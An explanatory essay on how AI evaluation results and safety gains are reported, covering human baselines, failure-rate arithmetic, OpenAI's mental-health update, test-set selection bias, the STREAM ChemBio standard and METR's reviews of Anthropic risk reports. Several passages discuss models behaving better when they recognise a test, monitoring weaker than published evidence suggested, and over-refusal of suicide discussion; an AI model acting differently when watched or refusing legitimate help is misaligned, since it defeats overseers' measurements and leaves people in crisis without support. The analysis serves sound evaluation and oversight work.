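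Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts describe their findings as being about AI or language models in general. A doctor who reads that "AI performs worse than physicians" may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap model from two years earlier. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they can't say how many such conclusions would not hold for a newer model.

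Human scores usually stay useful for longer than model scores. If researchers keep their questions private and publish the physicians' results on each question, they can compare next year's model with the same physicians without recruiting anyone.

### Do human norms fit uneven abilities?

Human abilities tend to be correlated, so a person's exam result is also evidence of abilities the exam doesn't test. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly summarise a meeting too. This inference is much less safe for AI systems. Compared with people who passed the bar exam, GPT-4 was at the 45th percentile overall, but at the 69th for multiple choice and the 15th for writing, so the overall percentile described neither part well.

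Newer models still perform unevenly across tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, despite strong results in coding.

Some critics go further and doubt that the same tasks are difficult for people and AI systems. If they are right, a shared scale would make little sense. Romero and colleagues reply that errors by people and models are correlated if researchers choose a good measure of difficulty. They cite experiments on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, and METR's finding that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. This evidence supports using human difficulty as a rough guide to difficulty for models, but it doesn't rule out large exceptions. Failures on easy tasks may also cause more trouble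 than failures on tasks everybody knows are hard.

To address unevenness, Burnell and colleagues propose reporting all ten percentiles instead of one overall score, so that a high result in reasoning can't hide a low one in social understanding. They accept that some human faculties may not matter for AI, and that AI systems probably have abilities that people lack, which a human percentile can't describe. They also say that anyone who plans to use a system for a particular job must test it on that job, whatever its profile.

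## Reported improvements in AI safety evaluations

AI developers often report a safety improvement as a percentage fall in failures. Here are two invented chatbots whose developers both announce "80 percent fewer harmful conversations":

| | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Failures removed per million conversations | Failures remaining per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2% | 0.4% | 16,000 | 4,000 |
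| Chatbot B | 0.02% | 0.004% | 160 | 40 |

The relative reduction is 1 − (rate after / rate before), or 0.8 in both cases. But chatbot A's new version still fails 100 times as often as chatbot B's new version and 20 times as often as chatbot B's old one. Readers need the starting rate to see how much the developer achieved, and the remaining rate to see how much risk is left.

Readers also need to know the denominator of a failure rate, such as replies, conversations or users. Suppose each reply has a 0.5 percent chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A conversation with 20 replies then has a 9.5 percent chance of containing a harmful one, and a user who has ten such conversations has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one. A developer could truthfully report any of these three figures as the failure rate.

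The severity of the failures also matters. If a chatbot's failures fall from 100 to 20 but the 10 dangerous ones all remain, the 80 percent reduction came entirely from mild failures.

### OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced responses falling short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. The update, released on October 3, 2025, changed how ChatGPT's default model responds to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI measured the change in real traffic, on sets of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations graded by software, and in clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 responses.

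| Topic | Reduction in real traffic | Failures on hard test, before and after | Reduction on hard test | Reduction according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% → 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI gave the share of acceptable responses on the hard tests, so readers can calculate the failure rates and the reductions. They can't do this for the other two measures, including the real-traffic measure behind the headline figure, because OpenAI published no failure rates for either the old model or the new one.

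OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment. A share of 0.15 percent is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. The corresponding shares of messages are lower, at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03 percent. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, so it isn't quite comparable to the user figure.

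These figures don't give the failure rate. About 500 in a million messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the old model answered 2 percent of those badly, a 65 percent reduction takes failures from 10 per million messages to 3.5. If it answered 20 percent badly, failures fall from 100 per million to 35.

Even the company has trouble finding such rare messages. Suppose its detector catches 450 of the 500 but also flags one in a thousand harmless messages, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. If the model answers 90 of the 450 badly and handles every false alarm well, its measured failure rate on flagged messages is about 6 percent. Halving the false alarms would raise this rate to about 9 percent with no change in the model. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its figures, and that later figures may not be comparable.

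Measuring traffic before and after a change also provides no comparison group. OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and users may have changed what they asked. To isolate the new model's effect, the company could give the old and new versions the same sample of past conversations and have graders rate the replies without knowing which version produced them.

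The clinicians' reductions are smaller than the others, partly because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, instead of the August version of GPT-5. Their ratings were also inconsistent. Any two clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was acceptable. They would agree about 74 percent of the time if each made random mistakes on about 15 percent of responses. With that many mistakes, a true fall in bad responses from 40 to 10 percent would look like a fall from 43 to 22 percent, so a 75 percent reduction would appear to be only 49 percent. The clinicians may therefore have understated the improvement, although some of their disagreements were probably real differences of opinion about good care.

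OpenAI disclosed more than many schools do. It named the old version, explained how it chose the test cases, gave the number of responses that clinicians rated on each topic and admitted that the clinicians often disagreed. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for both versions, including some that got worse. For example, the new version gave false answers to 52 percent of a set of factual questions, up from 49 percent.

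### Fewer failures, but worse ones

OpenAI's addendum mainly measures the share of responses that do not break its rules, so a slightly clumsy violation counts the same as a dangerous one. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos also compares the model with its predecessors, but emphasizes severity. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic reported that the model took overeager or mistaken actions less often than any earlier one. The company added that the model could be both the best-aligned so far and the one whose failures are most dangerous. A more capable model is likely to get more important work and less supervision.

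Suppose an old model makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 tasks, and each mistake takes an hour to repair. Its successor makes 2, but each takes 20 hours because the new model works on larger systems. The mistake rate has fallen by 80 percent, but total repair time per 1,000 tasks has risen from 10 hours to 40. A developer can show both changes by reporting failures separately for each level of severity, along with the kind of work the model was doing.

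Fewer failures can also mean that a model has become less useful. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's advice to other developers on building safety tests. A model that refuses any discussion of suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would leave a user in crisis without help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. It also recommends testing longer conversations, since people often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

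### Test sets built from an older model's failures

OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, because a test that every model passes can't show improvement. But choosing cases this way lowers the existing models' scores, so a new model will probably do better even if it is no safer overall.

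Suppose testers give a model 1,000 prompts. It fails 2 percent of the time on 900 ordinary prompts and half the time on 100 tricky ones. One run should produce about 68 failures (18 ordinary and 50 tricky), or 6.8 percent. The testers save those 68 prompts as a hard test, so the old model has a recorded score of zero on it. A new model with exactly the same abilities would pass about 43 of them, or 63 percent. This apparent gain is regression to the mean. Testers can detect it by running the old model again, which would also score about 63 percent.

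Rerunning the old model doesn't make the comparison fair if it fails the same prompts every time. Suppose the old model always fails the same 68 of 1,000 prompts, and the new model also always fails 68, 34 of them the same. On a hard test built from the old model's failures, the old model scores zero every time and the new one scores 50 percent. If the testers had built the test from the new model's failures, the scores would be reversed. On a fresh random sample of prompts, each model should fail about 6.8 percent of the time.

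OpenAI ran the August model on the new tests retrospectively. If these runs were separate from those used to choose the cases, they remove the effect of luck in the original failures, but the tests are still biased towards the old model's particular weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that the low starting scores reflect how the cases were selected, and warned that error rates on these tests do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

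On the two new tests, failures fell by 90 and 95 percent, according to the more precise scores in the addendum. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, they fell by 47 and 44 percent:

| Test | Failures, August version | Failures, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm, intent (existing) | 12.6% | 6.7% |
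| Self-harm, instructions (existing) | 19.5% | 11.0% |

The larger falls may partly reflect how OpenAI chose the new cases. But the company had also built the existing tests around cases that models handled badly, and it had worked on self-harm for longer, so there may have been less to fix. A rise from 27 to 93 percent is too large to attribute to selection alone without better evidence, especially since clinicians' assessments and real traffic also showed improvement.

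The tests may also overstate how well the new model performs because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to sensitive conversations both to train its models and to judge them. If the guides miss something that matters to people in distress, the models won't learn it from training and the scores won't show that it's missing. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this, but some of the same clinicians may have helped to write the ideal responses.

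The remedy is to report results on a fresh or random sample alongside those on the hard test. Sampling from all ChatGPT messages would be inefficient, since only about 50 in 100,000 contain signs of suicidal thinking. Testers could instead sample from the messages a detector flags, and check a smaller sample of the rest for cases it missed. OpenAI's estimates from real traffic already do much of this, and adding the failure rates before and after the update would make them far more useful.

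Testers need large samples to measure rare failures. To observe a fall from 20 failures to 4, they would need about 1,000 conversations with each version of chatbot A but 100,000 with each version of chatbot B. Even then, the 95 percent interval for the reduction would run from about 41 to 93 percent. If a test finds no failures in n conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3,000 failures per million when n is 1,000.

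A random sample can also show whether a safety measure has made ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of its work on risks that emerge over time, and found that everyday responses were broadly comparable with and without them and that users had no meaningful preference between the two.

### Reporting tests of dangerous abilities

Some safety tests measure what a model can do instead of how often it misbehaves. For example, a developer may test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has six groups of requirements:

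| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger that the test relates to, which scores would confirm it or rule it out, and an example question with a response |
| Test and marking | The number and type of questions, how the marking rules were written and checked, and who or what did the marking |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and how testers drew out its best performance |
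| Model's results | Average or best scores, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed to study results before release, and notable disagreements |

If people did the marking, the developer should say how well they agreed with each other. If an AI model did it, the developer should say whether anyone compared its marks with marks given by people or another model.

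The standard requires developers who use a human baseline to report the participants' scores, how testers elicited their best performance, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, then give and explain another point of comparison. An older model's score could serve, but it is a weak substitute. A rise from 40 to 50 percent shows that the new model does better on the test than the old one, but not whether either could replace an expert the attacker lacks.

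Developers who claim that training improved a model benefit from poor elicitation of the old model, but in a test of dangerous abilities they benefit if the new model does badly, because a low score is reassuring. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses and answers 25 of the other 30 correctly. It scores 25 percent, but someone who got round the refusals might get about 83 percent. A report that gives only the lower figure makes the model look less knowledgeable than it is, so the standard requires developers to name the safeguards that were active.

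Changes to a test can also spoil a comparison with an older model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended for its o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic. A model that guesses gets 25 percent on four-option questions but almost nothing on open-ended ones, so scores from the two versions can't show whether a model has improved.

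The standard assesses the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer could meet every requirement while using questions that have little to do with making weapons. Outsiders can use the standard to score published reports. Developers may leave out details that could help an attacker, but they should then give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

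### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviews by METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, show how much outsiders can learn from withheld evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after reading the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because its safeguards or training had made them safe. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

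The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published examples were therefore a biased selection, more favourable than those withheld. A reader of only the public version could have agreed that the risk was low, but would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

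The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company removed nothing, and they made minor edits after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. Readers may still wonder whether Anthropic would have vetoed a harsher review, but this one was critical enough to suggest that the company was willing to allow criticism.

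In an earlier review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and feared that "evaluation awareness" had weakened the results, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails 5 percent of the time in ordinary use but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, it fails 1 percent of them. If its successor recognises 96 percent, it fails only 0.2 percent. The developer could report 80 percent fewer failures although users would see no improvement. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

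Failures can also go uncounted because nobody records them. The Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) describes an incident from the August report. For 11 months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs, so any failure rate calculated from those logs would have left out this traffic. Anthropic later used a model to search all 133 million conversations and found 1,197 suspicious ones, about 9 per million. That rate depends on how many suspicious conversations the model missed. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

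Between its February and August reports, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It deserves credit for publishing a change for the worse. But the *Risk Report* (2026) also lists new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Ratings against a new threshold cannot be compared with older ones, just as a school's pass rates cannot be compared before and after it moves the pass mark.

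METR had much more access for its next review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's view that the public risk report understated how much AI development at Anthropic was speeding up. METR had written a separate report of about 100 pages on that acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

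Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the acceleration could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. These are reasonable grounds for hiding technical methods, and the danger of helping attackers is a good reason to hide answers about weapons, but these reasons are weaker grounds for hiding how many failures occurred and how serious they were.

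A developer could withhold the details of some incidents and still publish the counts. For instance, it could write: "We recorded 40 serious incidents in 2 million agent tasks, compared with 60 in 1 million the year before. We describe 25 of the 40 here. The 15 we withhold include six of the eight most severe. An outside reviewer has read all 40 and considers our public account more reassuring than the full record."
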